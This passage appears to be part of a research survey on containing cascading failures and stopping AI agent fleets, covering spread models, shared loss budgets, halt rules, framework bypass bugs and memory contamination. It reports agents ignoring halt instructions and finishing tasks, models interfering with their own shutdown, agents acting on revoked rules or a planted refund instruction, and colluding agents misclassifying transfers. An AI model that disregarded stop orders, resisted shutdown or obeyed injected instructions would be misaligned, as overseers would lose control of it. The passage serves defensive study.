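
An agent's m is the number of agents it has links to, multiplied by the chance that a failure spreads across each link. With eight links and a 10% chance per link, m is 0.8. If staff divide the system into segments and half of each agent's links cross a boundary, cutting those links lowers m to 0.4. Halving the chance of spread per link has the same effect. This could happen if neighbouring agents run on different models and an attack that works on one often fails on the next.

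Nagaraj and Lee calculate how far failures spread in a large fleet with random links when m, the average number of other agents each failing agent brings down early in an outbreak, is above 1. A major outbreak reaches a share S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−mS). For m = 1.5, S is about 58%, or about 583 agents in a fleet of 1,000. The chance that a single failure sets off a major outbreak is also about 58%; otherwise the spread dies out early.

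Dividing that fleet into four isolated segments limits the outbreak to about 146 agents, or 58% of one segment. The proof keeps m at 1.5 inside each segment, as if agents replaced their lost links with new ones in the same segment. If staff cut the links between segments and agents don't replace them, each agent keeps about a quarter of its links, m falls to about 0.4, and the expected total is 1.6 failures. The estimate of 1.6 failures is more relevant in the first hours of an emergency, when agents have had little time to form new links.

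The limit applies to each starting point. An attacker who compromises one agent in every segment can cause as large an outbreak as before.

Agents can also spread harm by persuasion. A compromised agent can make a request look authorised, and a second agent then carries it out with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the technical one, which runs through shared tools and credentials. If the technical links give an m of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a major outbreak reaches about 31% of the fleet, though a team that checked only the technical links would think the fleet was safe.

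Staff who cut network links but let the agents keep exchanging messages may therefore stop only part of the spread. The simple addition assumes that a persuaded agent spreads harm as effectively as one whose software an attacker controls. This may overstate the danger when the persuaded agent has carried out only one bad request.

### The floor under irreversible loss

Cutting links doesn't help with the harm the first agent has already done. Nagaraj and Lee compare three ways to address that harm. Review detects and blocks harmful actions, reversibility lets an operator undo them or limits their reach, and prevention makes some actions impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to take them.

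They measure risk by expected shortfall, which here means the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Their theorem says that without prevention, this average can't fall below

smallest catastrophic loss × chance of a catastrophe ÷ 1%

as long as the chance is below 1%. In their example, the smallest catastrophic loss is $50,000 and the chance is just under 0.6%, so the floor is at least $29,700. The simulated floor is higher, about $148,000, because most of the simulated catastrophes cost more than the minimum. The organisation tolerates only $2,500, so it can't meet its target with any amount of review or reversibility. The cheapest combination of controls that does meet the target makes about 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible.

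The result depends on these assumptions:

- Review and reversibility can reduce recoverable losses almost to zero.
- Neither has any effect on the irreversible loss.
- Prevention reduces the irreversible loss in proportion to the share of dangerous actions it removes.
- The organisation judges its controls by the worst 1% of cases, under the worst of several scenarios.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the second assumption won't hold for every system. If review can block some irreversible actions, the floor falls by the same proportion. A check that stopped 99 of every 100 would reduce the $148,000 to about $1,480. To block an irreversible action, a control must act before the action takes effect. A person who must approve a transfer before it leaves can do that, even though the paper would class the approval as review.

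The paper extends the result to a large fleet that shares a model. With the ordinary risk of catastrophe set to zero, the floor per agent is

loss per catastrophe × share of agents exposed × chance that an exposed agent acts × share of dangerous actions still possible × chance of the shared trigger ÷ 1%

A made-up example assumes a $50,000 loss, 80% of agents exposed, a 50% chance that each acts, no prevention and a 0.5% chance of the trigger. The floor is then $10,000 per agent, whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million. Preventing half of the dangerous actions lowers it to $5,000. Moving half of the exposed agents to a different model has the same effect, so prevention isn't the only way to lower the floor in the fleet version.

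In the model, the trigger reaches every exposed agent at once, so staff have no time to move any of them. A real fault may arrive more slowly. If a bad update rolls out over six hours and staff stop it after the first hour, most of the fleet may never receive it.

Agents that copy one another raise the floor further. If each agent passes on half of its peers' average behaviour, the floor doubles. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that if agents defer to each other more under stress, a fleet can fail together even when every agent uses a different model. They conjecture that deference does increase under stress. In an experiment they cite, language models without special instructions followed their own information more often than human finance professionals did, but nobody has tested whether this changes under stress.

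### Halting everything downstream

An operator who knows which agents depend on which can trace a particular failure instead of relying on averages. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes halting every agent that relies on a failed agent's output, directly or through other agents.

One example applies the rule to an invented bank with 17 agents and 15 links between them. When the agent that executes trades fails its behavioural test, the rule halts six other agents.

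| Halted agent | Links from the failed agent | Healthy direct supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit monitor | 1 | None |
| Counterparty exposure calculator | 1 | None |
| Limit-breach alerting | 2 | Portfolio risk aggregator |
| Internal data retriever | 2 | None |
| Reference data lookup | 2 | None |
| Reporting formatter | 3 | Document classification |

The other ten agents keep running. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that the rule halts exactly the agents downstream of the failure, but this follows from how they wrote the rule. The proof doesn't show that harm would have reached those six agents, all of which had passed their own tests.

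#### What the halt costs

Three of the six monitor the bank's trading risk. The bank would lose its position monitor and its breach alerts just when its trading agent had failed, perhaps with positions still open. It might be better to keep the alerting agent running on data from the healthy risk aggregator and mark the position monitor's data as unreliable. The simulation doesn't assign a value to the halted work, so it can't show whether the protection outweighs the loss of that work.

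The bank can roughly estimate each agent's chance of contamination if it can guess how often bad output crosses a link. At 50% per link, the chance is 50% for the two nearest agents, 25% for the next three and 12.5% for the reporting formatter. If halting an agent costs $1,000 an hour and letting a contaminated one run costs $5,000, a halt is worthwhile only above a 20% chance. The rule would then be right to halt the first five agents, but it would also halt the formatter unnecessarily.

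The paper's severity score could mislead staff here. It adds 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each halted one, so the formatter gets the largest increase, 25 points, even though it's the furthest from the failure. The score reflects how many upstream agents have failed or halted, which may have little to do with the chance that bad data reached the agent being scored.

False alarms are disruptive under this rule because each one can halt a whole branch. The paper's monitoring system reduces this danger by sending small deviations in an agent's written reasoning to a person and triggering a halt only for larger ones. But a small deviation in a top-tier agent also triggers a halt if nobody resolves it within two days. Calibration also matters because one common method flagged about 90% of healthy top-tier agents for review in the simulation.

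The framework also suspends an agent whenever its underlying model changes and keeps it suspended until it passes new tests. If all 17 agents used the same model, a routine update by the model's developer would stop all of them at once.

### A shared budget for fifty purchasing agents

Blocking downstream agents doesn't help when many agents make the same mistake independently. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates this case and tests a pre-commit limit shared by the whole fleet. The limit is a budget for residual loss, so an order that the company can mostly recover uses less of it than one it can't cancel.

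The simulated company has 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. An agent can spend up to $50,000 per order, with a limit on how often it can order. The company tolerates a total loss of up to $250,000 across all agents in one trading day.

The day lasts 1,000 time steps, called ticks. Normally, the fleet proposes about one order every 40 ticks. Then an alert about rising prices reaches every agent, and for 50 ticks they propose an average of 2.5 orders per tick. That makes about 125 orders during the alert, compared with about 24 in the rest of the day. The median order is about $15,000, and the company recovers 75% of the price on average, so it loses about $3,750 on an order of that size.

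Mohammadi ran each version 300 times.

| Control | Average loss compared with the tolerated loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual caps, 50 agents | 2.4 times | $600,000 |
| Individual caps, 1,000 agents | 48 times | $12 million |
| Circuit breaker, instant observation | 1.03 times | $257,500 |
| Circuit breaker, 50-tick lag | 2.2 times | $550,000 |
| Shared budget | About 0.48 times | $120,000 |

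With individual caps, the 50 agents exceeded the tolerated loss in every run, although no order broke its own cap. Ten agents stayed within the tolerated loss, and 200 reached 9.7 times that amount. The multiple grows partly because the set-up keeps the tolerated loss at $250,000, even with 1,000 agents. A real company that grew that much might accept a larger loss, but probably not one 48 times as large.

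#### Why the circuit breaker was late

The circuit breaker halted the fleet when the observed loss reached $250,000. With instant observation, the loss slightly exceeded that threshold because the breaker acted only after the orders had gone through. The 50-tick observation lag was as long as the burst of orders, so with that lag the breaker did little better than the individual caps.

The instant breaker exceeded the loss limit by only $7,500, so setting its threshold at 95% of the tolerated loss would probably have kept the average loss within the limit. It also let the company do about twice as much business as the shared budget did. A lower threshold would help the slow breaker much less, because most of the orders could still go through before it reacted.

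#### How the reservation works

The shared budget reserves an amount for each order before the order goes out:

1. An agent proposes an order.
2. Trusted software outside the agent identifies the type of order and sets a charge for it.
3. The software checks the charge against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company, all in one indivisible operation.
4. If the charge would push any of them over its limit, the software refuses the order. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three.
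5. The software confirms the charge when the order goes through, or releases it if someone cancels.

Combining the check with the reservation prevents the overspending that simultaneous orders could cause under AP2's total budget. The agent can't influence the charge, so a failing agent can't make an order look safer than it is.

In the simulation, each order was charged at 52% of its value, because the loss stayed at or below that level in 95% of cases. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget. After 32 such orders, the fleet has reserved $249,600, and the software refuses the next one. Together, the 32 orders lose an average of $120,000, which explains the figure of 0.48.

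None of the 300 runs with the shared budget exceeded the tolerated loss. When an attacker split $1.5 million of transfers into many small ones, individual caps allowed the full amount through, while the shared budget allowed $459,000. Splitting a transfer doesn't reduce its total charge. A further limit on each agent's share lowered the amount to $200,000.

The accounting was fast, with a median of 2.6 microseconds per order, but the test ran in one machine's memory and kept no permanent record. A company with agents in several data centres would have to coordinate the budget between them, which takes longer and can fail if the network fails.

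#### What the budget blocks

The budget let through all routine orders before the alert but only 14% during it. If the price rise was real, many of the refused orders were good. The company would miss roughly 107 of about 125 proposed orders. If each order costs $15,000 and waiting adds 10%, buying them all later would cost an extra $160,500, which the simulation doesn't count.

Routine orders after the alert are disrupted too, because the fleet has used up the day's budget. Mohammadi tried letting an authority approve up to 50 extra orders per day. This restored 93% of later business and added $75,000 to the recorded risk. But the authority would need to know which orders mattered most and be available to decide.

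Separate limits for each workflow also help. When a failing workflow shared a budget with a healthy one, the healthy one completed 48% of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the total budget raised that to 89%. Enlarging the whole budget is riskier. When it was set at twice the tolerated loss, up to 33% of runs exceeded the company's limit.

#### Wrong prices and shared losses

The budget works only if its charges are set accurately. When Mohammadi set them at half the correct level, the fleet exceeded the tolerated loss in 32% of runs, with no sign of trouble in the accounts. At four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed spending went through. Overcharging is easier to notice because staff see the refusals.

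In another test, colluding agents got the system to treat final transfers as refundable. They moved $1 million, and losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Trusted software is supposed to prevent this by classifying each transfer, but someone still has to write the classification correctly.

Correlated losses are harder to fix. Suppose the price alert also causes suppliers to refuse cancellations, so the company recovers only 25% of each order instead of 75%. If this affected all 32 orders in the earlier calculation, the company would lose $360,000, but the accounts would still show $249,600. In the simulation, the fleet exceeded the tolerated loss in 59% of runs.

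Raising the charges as soon as recovery worsens would help, but the system must first detect the change. With a five-tick delay, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and a ten-tick delay was no better than never detecting the change. The shared budget needs no detection while the charges are right, but it depends on fast detection when conditions change. Charging the full price of every order would cover the worst case, but the budget would then admit only 16 orders of $15,000 instead of 32.

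Some evidence suggests that agents respond alike to a shared trigger. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 records from two public tests of AI agents and found that the task largely determined which outside action an agent took. When many runs met the same malicious instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action, though their users had given them different tasks. These were separate test runs, not a working fleet, and they don't show whether suppliers' refunds would fall at the same time.

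### Circuit breakers across organisations

A company can set budgets only for its own agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes controls for a market in which agents with different owners trade services. Its main concern is that many limited agents could together become as capable as a general AI system.

Their circuit breakers resemble the graduated halts that stock exchanges use. The mildest response raises the cost of transactions or limits requests for particular agents or parts of the market. The most severe pauses all non-essential agent activity. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of computing power, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

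These triggers could react sooner than the breaker in the purchasing simulation because they measure activity rather than loss. The price alert raised the simulated order rate a hundredfold. A rule that halted the fleet after ten orders within ten ticks would have acted about four ticks into the burst, after roughly $37,500 of losses. It would also have stopped a legitimate rush to buy, and an agent that placed one bad order an hour would never trigger it. A market could therefore combine an activity breaker with a budget, which also catches slow losses.

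#### Delays

Slowing agents down can be enough when staff need only a little more time. In the earlier cascade, where m is 2 and each round takes five minutes, 127 agents have failed after half an hour. If a limit on messages stretches each round to 20 minutes, only 3 have failed by then. The limit doesn't reduce m, though, so the cascade continues unless someone uses the extra time to cut it.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest small taxes on transactions between agents and monitored gateways between parts of the market. For example, an agent that runs code would have to go through a gateway to contact one that retrieves data. In an emergency, the operator could also disable high-risk functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves. Taxes are the weakest of these measures against a failing agent, because a higher price may not deter an agent that is already wasting its owner's money.

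#### Stopping and restarting

The proposal calls for a record of every task an agent has started or passed on, including to other companies' agents, so that authorised overseers can interrupt all of those tasks. Every agent would also have a verified identity linked to its legal owner, so the overseers would know whom to call.

Under the proposal, the market would resume full operation after a halt once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. It would also need safe restart procedures in case the halt was a mistake. Restarting is harder with several organisations than with one, because the buyer and seller need to agree which orders went through before either agent resumes.

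The scheme requires a market operator with power over every participant. Agents dealing with each other on the open internet have no such operator, and a company may refuse to let a competitor or a foreign authority halt its agents. Even inside the market, someone has to decide before the pause which activity is essential. Tomašev and colleagues describe the controls without testing them, and they acknowledge that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with the number of decisions.

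### How much depends on the assumed numbers

Small errors in m matter most when m is close to 1. The expected total is 5 failures when m is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9, and 20 when it is 0.95. An operator who has seen only a handful of incidents would struggle to tell these values apart. In the random-link model with m at 0.8, about 45% of failures stop at the first agent, so three incidents in a row would all stop there about 9% of the time. An operator who had seen only those three might conclude that failures don't spread.

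The ranking of controls can also change with the assumptions. Suppose the 125 extra orders in the purchasing simulation arrived over 500 ticks instead of 50. A circuit breaker with a 50-tick lag would then let through about 14 orders after the loss reached $250,000, adding about $52,000. The final loss would be about 1.2 times the tolerated loss instead of 2.2 times. The slow breaker did badly in the simulation because the burst was short, and nobody knows how long such bursts usually last in real fleets.

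Simulations also leave out much of what people and markets do. In Mohammadi's simulation, heavy buying doesn't push prices up further, which makes the losses look too small. It also has no employees who phone a supplier to cancel an order, which may make the losses look too large. Running the simulation 300 times reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct either omission.

Nagaraj and Lee say the main unsolved problem is estimating real values for their model. Experiments with live agents can supply some of them, such as how often one agent's mistake causes another's. A company can get others from its own records, including how many agents respond to the same alert, how quickly staff notice, and how much suppliers refund when dozens of cancellations arrive on the same day.

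## Whether agents stop when told to: controlled experiments

An order to stop can fail because the model ignores it, because the software around the model lets actions through anyway, or because other agents and stored data continue the harm after the first agent stops. Experiments so far have mostly used small, artificial tasks.

### Asking the model to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent is to ask it to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) designed a standard message that a server can send to any agent using it. The message starts with a marker that software can recognise, then tells the agent to run no more commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator.

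In the main test, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. The instruction to halt came after the first or second command, either at the end of the command's output or as a separate message in the conversation. The agents carried on in all 40 runs and ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the check.

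The position of the halt affected only whether the agents noticed it. None of the 20 agents that received it in the command output mentioned it. All 20 that received it in the conversation did, but they tended to finish the job first. Ignoring orders in a tool's output can be sensible, because attackers hide instructions there and a malicious server could stop any model that obeyed every halt it read. That reason doesn't justify finishing the job after receiving a halt in the conversation.

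On the same server check, with the halt in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%), while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. With so few runs, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

An agent's behaviour at login does not reliably predict whether it will stop later. When a notice at login prohibited automated access, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and Gemini in 11. Munirathinam suggests that withdrawing is easier before an agent has started work. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this explanation, but Gemini was more likely to stop mid-task than to withdraw at the start.

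A notice to slow down had no measurable effect on agents. An operator who wants to reduce the rate of harm therefore has to impose a rate limit from outside the agent, for example by having the harness or the service refuse excess requests.

These results come from small samples and mostly older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from 2024. The server check only read information, so continuing it did no damage. A model might respond differently if it were spending money or deleting files.

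### Tests on newer models

Munirathinam's last experiment included a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On a simulated task where the tool output contained an instruction to halt, the model stopped by itself in at most 5 of 20 runs.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what agents do when they have read an approval and someone then withdraws it. The agents' instructions stated the rule on authorisation in advance. Across 18 tasks, timely notice of the withdrawal prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by agents running on GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by agents running on Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, agents on all five models mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. The figures for Fable count only the requests that its provider answered.

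This result is more encouraging than the server check, but it doesn't show that newer models are better at stopping. Santos-Grueiro's agents knew the rule beforehand and had to give up a particular action, whereas Munirathinam's had to abandon a whole task when given an unexpected order. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that some models have also interfered with their own shutdown despite instructions to allow it.

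Sending a clear notice is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and some models comply. An operator should send it in the conversation and block the agent's actions at the same time.

### Stopping the harness

Munirathinam also tested a stop that doesn't depend on the model complying. The harness scanned every tool result for the halt marker and ended the agent's loop as soon as it found one, before the model could choose another step. This worked in all 120 runs across six models, and the harness didn't stop any of the 60 runs without a halt. When the same models received only the request to halt, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. In the other runs, they took a total of 195 more actions.

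The 23% average depends heavily on which models Munirathinam chose. Gemini accounts for 20 of the 28 stops, so the other five models together stopped in only 8% of their runs. A company should therefore test the model it uses.

The harness's perfect score mainly confirms that the code works with real models, because the code always stops the agent once the marker arrives. The harness can act only when a tool returns a result, so a tool that takes ten minutes could delay the stop by ten minutes. It also doesn't stop a script that the agent has started outside the loop.

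### Four failures in agent frameworks

Many companies build their harness on a framework, a software library with ready-made controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out an agent. Khan tested six frameworks and found four ways an action can get past those controls.

| Failure | How it happens | Where Khan reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Action during an approval pause | The framework pauses one branch of the work while a parallel branch carries on | LangGraph in Python and JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
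| Repeat on resumption | The framework restarts a step from the beginning and repeats an action it had completed | LangGraph in Python and JavaScript |
| Action after cancellation | The operator sees that the run has ended, but a tool finishes its work afterwards | All six, depending on how the tool runs |
| Action after a timeout | The framework reports that time is up, but the action still takes effect | LangGraph in Python and JavaScript, Microsoft Agent Framework |

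The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for human review only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to bypass. It has a different fault with timeouts. It reports them only after the action has finished, so the operator waits past the deadline and the unwanted action still happens.

Each of Khan's model-free test programs contains one control and one action that writes a line to a log. The log shows whether the action happened when it shouldn't have, and the result doesn't depend on variations in a model's behavior or in prompt wording.

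The failure during an approval pause is the most serious, because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval. For example, the purchasing agent might pause to ask a manager about a $400 order while a parallel branch of the same step places that order. The framework pauses only the branch that asked the question, so the supplier already has the order by the time the manager rejects it.

The parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could make a decision, so a faster manager wouldn't help. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

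The pause does hold back later work. Khan tested 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 parallel actions in the same step as the pause ran. During the pause, none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps ran, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path. A developer could therefore avoid this failure on LangGraph by never putting an approval and an action in the same step, though the work would be slower.

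Whether these failures are bugs is debatable, because parallel branches save time and the frameworks don't formally promise that one pause will stop all of them. Khan replies that an operator who requires approval for a refund reasonably expects no refund until someone approves it. Better behaviour is also possible, since three of the frameworks save completed work to avoid repeating it, and the OpenAI Agents SDK won't set its own timeout on a kind of tool that it can't interrupt.

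#### How often live models trigger the fault

The 215 failures Khan recorded in 1,200 live runs came from three LangGraph tasks that tend to let an action through during an approval pause. With 300 runs each, GPT-4o caused 133 failures, Llama 3.3 caused 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused 26 and DeepSeek caused none. The action got through whenever a model planned the actions in parallel, so the failure rate depends entirely on how often the model does that. A company that switches models could go from no failures to many without changing anything else.

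The more natural customer-service tasks came from τ-bench, a test set that Khan didn't write. On these tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time. GPT-4o combined two changes in 9 of the 52 batches that contained an action needing approval, while Claude never did.

Tasks with two independent actions are riskier. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both actions together in all 500 runs. Such tasks are common enough to matter. In τ-bench, 45 of the 115 retail tasks require at least two changes.

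Khan also found 13 public reports of these controls failing for other users. The reports cover three of the four failures, but none describes an action going through while someone was still deciding on it. An operator might never notice this failure, or might blame the tool for it.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate, which every action must pass before it takes effect. The gate follows four rules:

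- Hold an action until someone has decided on it.
- Cancel the action if the decision is no.
- Refuse a second copy of an action that has already gone through.
- Refuse any action from a run that someone has cancelled.

With the gate in place, no action got through early in any of the 1,200 live runs. Khan also planted a malicious refund instruction in a support ticket, and models followed it and triggered the fault in 121 of 400 runs. The gate held every one of those refunds, which the framework alone let through. On τ-bench, the gate added about a millisecond per change and refused no legitimate changes.

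These results depend on every action passing through the gate, including any order that the purchasing agent places by running commands on a computer. Khan uses operating-system controls to force network traffic through the gate, but these don't cover files or memory that programs on the same machine share. Models can also call tools that don't exist, as Llama did in 117 of 1,000 runs, so the software has to refuse those calls or send them through the gate too.

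Switching to more robust software is only a partial alternative. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system designed to keep long jobs going after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat completed actions, but the other three failures could still occur.

#### When approval lapses at the last moment

An approval can become invalid after the gate checks it but before the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by moving the last check into the service that makes the change. The service confirms the approval and makes the change in one indivisible operation, so nobody can withdraw the approval in between.

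The check has to test all the facts about an approval together. In one of the paper's examples, someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Software that checks each fact separately could find a live approval (number 3) and a matching version (from number 4) and let the change through, even though no live approval covers version 8.

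In coding tasks where someone withdrew permission to publish, a service that checked only the file's version published all 12 changes from GPT, Fable and Sonnet agents. The service with the full check published none. When it refused agents that had received no earlier notice, they published to a separate staging environment in 11 of 12 cases, as their instructions allowed.

The agents kept doing useful work by switching to staging. The switch also shows that an agent may try an alternative as soon as an action is blocked, so an operator who blocks an action should check which alternatives are still available.

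### Cutting off and pausing groups of agents

An operator with many agents needs to stop the faulty ones quickly and leave the others running. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested a way to do this automatically. When an attacker tried to use a decoy login service, the service raised an alert, and a gateway then revoked that client's access to the real records, even though the client held a valid key.

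The gateway revoked the client 13 milliseconds after the decoy recorded the login. The first refused request came within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login attempt. Another client completed all 100 of its requests.

Detection took much longer in a test with a group of agents. The gateway offered them a fake key and cut off three of them, each when it first used the key, 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. The other agents kept their access. Nearly all the delay came before the alert, so faster revocation would have saved little time.

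Narrow revocation can still cut off the wrong agent. In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one instead, and the gateway revoked its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block in these tests. The agents ran on small models with 4 to 10 billion parameters, and each group test ran only once, so the error rate is unknown.

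#### The trial with 16 agents

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that can pause many agents at once across a computing cluster. Each agent may run only while it holds a lease, a permission that expires after a few seconds unless a group of coordinator programs renews it, so an agent stops if its lease isn't renewed.

Sixteen agents running on Google's small Gemma 4 model each had to run a physics simulation and report the result. Metere then shut down two of the four coordinators, which left too few to renew any leases. All 16 agents and the four simulations running at that moment paused within 7.9 seconds. No agent sent a new request to its model during the 10.2-second pause. Every agent resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted.

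In a second trial, Metere simulated the removal of one agent's security device. The system ended that agent's simulation within 58 milliseconds and expelled the agent, while the other 15 continued. In an earlier test, the system killed one of the 16 parts of an ordinary parallel simulation, and the whole job stopped because the parts depended on each other.

While Metere was building the trial, the pause signal at first reached the agents but not the simulations they had started, because those ran in separate sessions. An operator could easily overlook this fault. Metere fixed it by sending the signal to every process descended from the agent.

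With leases, agents stop by default when they lose their connection. With a ten-second lease, the purchasing agent could place at most one more $400 order after losing contact. But a brief fault in the coordinators also pauses every healthy agent, including a trading agent halfway through a hedge. A longer lease reduces these false stops but delays the ones that are needed.

The evidence is limited because Metere works for Enclawed, which develops the system, and everything ran on a single computer instead of a real cluster. The leases also don't detect wrong answers. In a run without a pause, all 16 agents kept their leases throughout, but only five reported a correct result.

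### Harm that continues through memory

Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has written. Many agents keep notes in a shared memory system, which often marks outdated facts as revoked instead of deleting them. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether that mark keeps other agents from acting on those facts.

Each memory system received an old rule that permitted something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and a new rule that prohibited it. An agent then asked an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The tests covered nine such scenarios and nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.

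Graphiti in its normal settings and mem0 with its usual filter switched off both returned the revoked rule every time and ranked it above the new one. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). They never took it when a filter removed revoked records before they saw them.

Telling the model to disregard outdated rules lowered the rate only to 37%. The text the model received didn't identify which rule was outdated, so the model had to guess. Old rules also tended to be worded more firmly, which may have made them look more authoritative.

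#### The second agent

Shen and colleagues next gave agents tools that looked real but did nothing. The first agent used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs and wrote its decision in a journal. When a second agent then received an ordinary question, it repeated the dangerous action in 42 of those 62 cases. It did so in 13 cases when the filter was applied as it read the memory.

The filter missed the journal because it was a new record that nobody had marked as revoked. An operator who withdraws a bad instruction therefore also has to find the notes that agents wrote while following it.

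The size of this problem depends on how notes enter the memory. When the researchers saved each unsafe decision as an explicit record, a new agent behind the filter chose the unsafe action 72% of the time, and the third new agent in the sequence did so 83% of the time. When Graphiti selected what to keep, it discarded most of the notes or marked them as outdated, leaving only 22 of 358 active. The rates of unsafe choices then ranged from 8% to 13%. A company that records everything its agents decide may be more exposed than one that lets the memory system select what to keep.

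A guard on the tools refused commands that looked dangerous, but the agents used dangerous tools in 62 of 360 runs with or without it. The revoked rule led them to actions that weren't on the guard's list.

### Faults in teams of agents

A common safeguard is to have one agent review another's work. Shen and colleagues tested this with three agents that shared a memory. The first carried out a task, a reviewer independently stated what the rules required, and the third planned the next request. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 341 of 354 runs (96%).

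Most of this agreement arose because the first agent and the reviewer had both read the same revoked rule. When the first agent wrote no journal, the reviewer still agreed with it in 82% of the unsafe runs. The journal accounts for the other 14 or so percentage points. Cutting the link between the two agents would therefore have achieved little. Filtering the memory for all three agents eliminated the unsafe actions in all 810 runs.

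The filter has to cover every agent. If an operator applies it to the first agent but forgets the reviewer, the reviewer still reads the revoked rule and may reject a correct action.

Many faults in teams of agents are too rare or dangerous to wait for in a live system, so other researchers plant them (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026). *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reports tests of six team designs on questions that require several facts. The teams answered less accurately when the planted error was in the task description all the agents shared than when it reached only one agent. An operator who sees several agents failing together should therefore check what they all read before tracing messages between them.

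Cutting messages still matters when one agent is the source of an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) presents a software layer that controls messages between agents to keep an error from spreading, without retraining the models. Its tests count each agent as either having adopted the error or not, which may miss an agent that only partly believes a false claim but relaxes a safety rule because of it. The checks also take time, which could be a problem for agents that must respond immediately.

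The source of a failure can be hard to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. In a common pattern, one agent forms a false belief and sends it to a second agent, which acts on it. If an operator isolates only the second agent because its misbehavior is visible, the first can pass the false belief on again.

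In 26 of the 95 runs, a second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure. An operator who finds one cause and restarts the team could therefore soon face another failure. The sample included only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often teams fail or how many errors they correct on their own.

### Undoing what agents have done

There are few good tests of undoing an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, separates three tasks: restoring the agent's own records, compensating for a half-finished job, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. It ranks rollback in general as the rarest capability in the research it covers, and reversing outside effects in particular as even less common.

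Most available tools restore an environment the operator controls. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that returns both the agent's working context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint. The agent keeps a record of its failed attempts, which can help it avoid repeating them.

That record can also mislead the agent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that notes from before a rollback may no longer be true. If an agent notes that it has deleted a file and the rollback then restores it, the agent may act as if the file were still gone. The notes therefore need to separate lessons, such as "this command deletes too much", from claims about the current state.

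According to the same paper, AgentRewind relies mainly on the agent to start the recovery. This works when the agent notices its mistake, for example because a test fails. But an agent that thinks it is doing well has no reason to roll back, so staff need their own way to trigger the rollback in an emergency.

Even a perfect rollback of the purchasing agent's computer wouldn't cancel an order at a supplier, and a lab environment without real suppliers can't measure how often cancellations succeed.

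### Customers, suppliers and staff

None of these experiments involved live customers, a long list of suppliers or staff under pressure, and each could make stopping harder.

In Khan's tests, the tools returned prepared answers with no delay. In a live service, customers keep sending requests during a pause, and their software may resend failed requests. If a customer-service agent normally handles 200 requests an hour, an hour's pause leaves at least 200 waiting. Metere's agents had no such backlog when they resumed.

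Santos-Grueiro's method requires the service making a change to check the approval as it makes the change. A company can build this check into its own databases, but it would be hard to persuade 40 suppliers to do the same. For orders to those suppliers, the last reliable check is the one before the order leaves the company.

Perhaps the largest omission in Khan's demonstrations is staff. A script supplied the manager's decision, but in practice a person has to read and understand each action. If the gate holds 200 actions and each takes 30 seconds to review, one employee needs 100 minutes. Khan acknowledges that people can trust automated systems too much. An employee with customers waiting might approve the whole batch, releasing the harmful actions with the rest.

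## What trading halts and kill switches have done: the record of financial markets

Trading firms and exchanges have long used most of the controls now proposed for AI agents. Unlike in the laboratory tests, other firms were reacting and staff were making decisions within minutes. Exchanges also record orders and prices in detail, so researchers can measure what happened before and after a stop.

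### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated system traded shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

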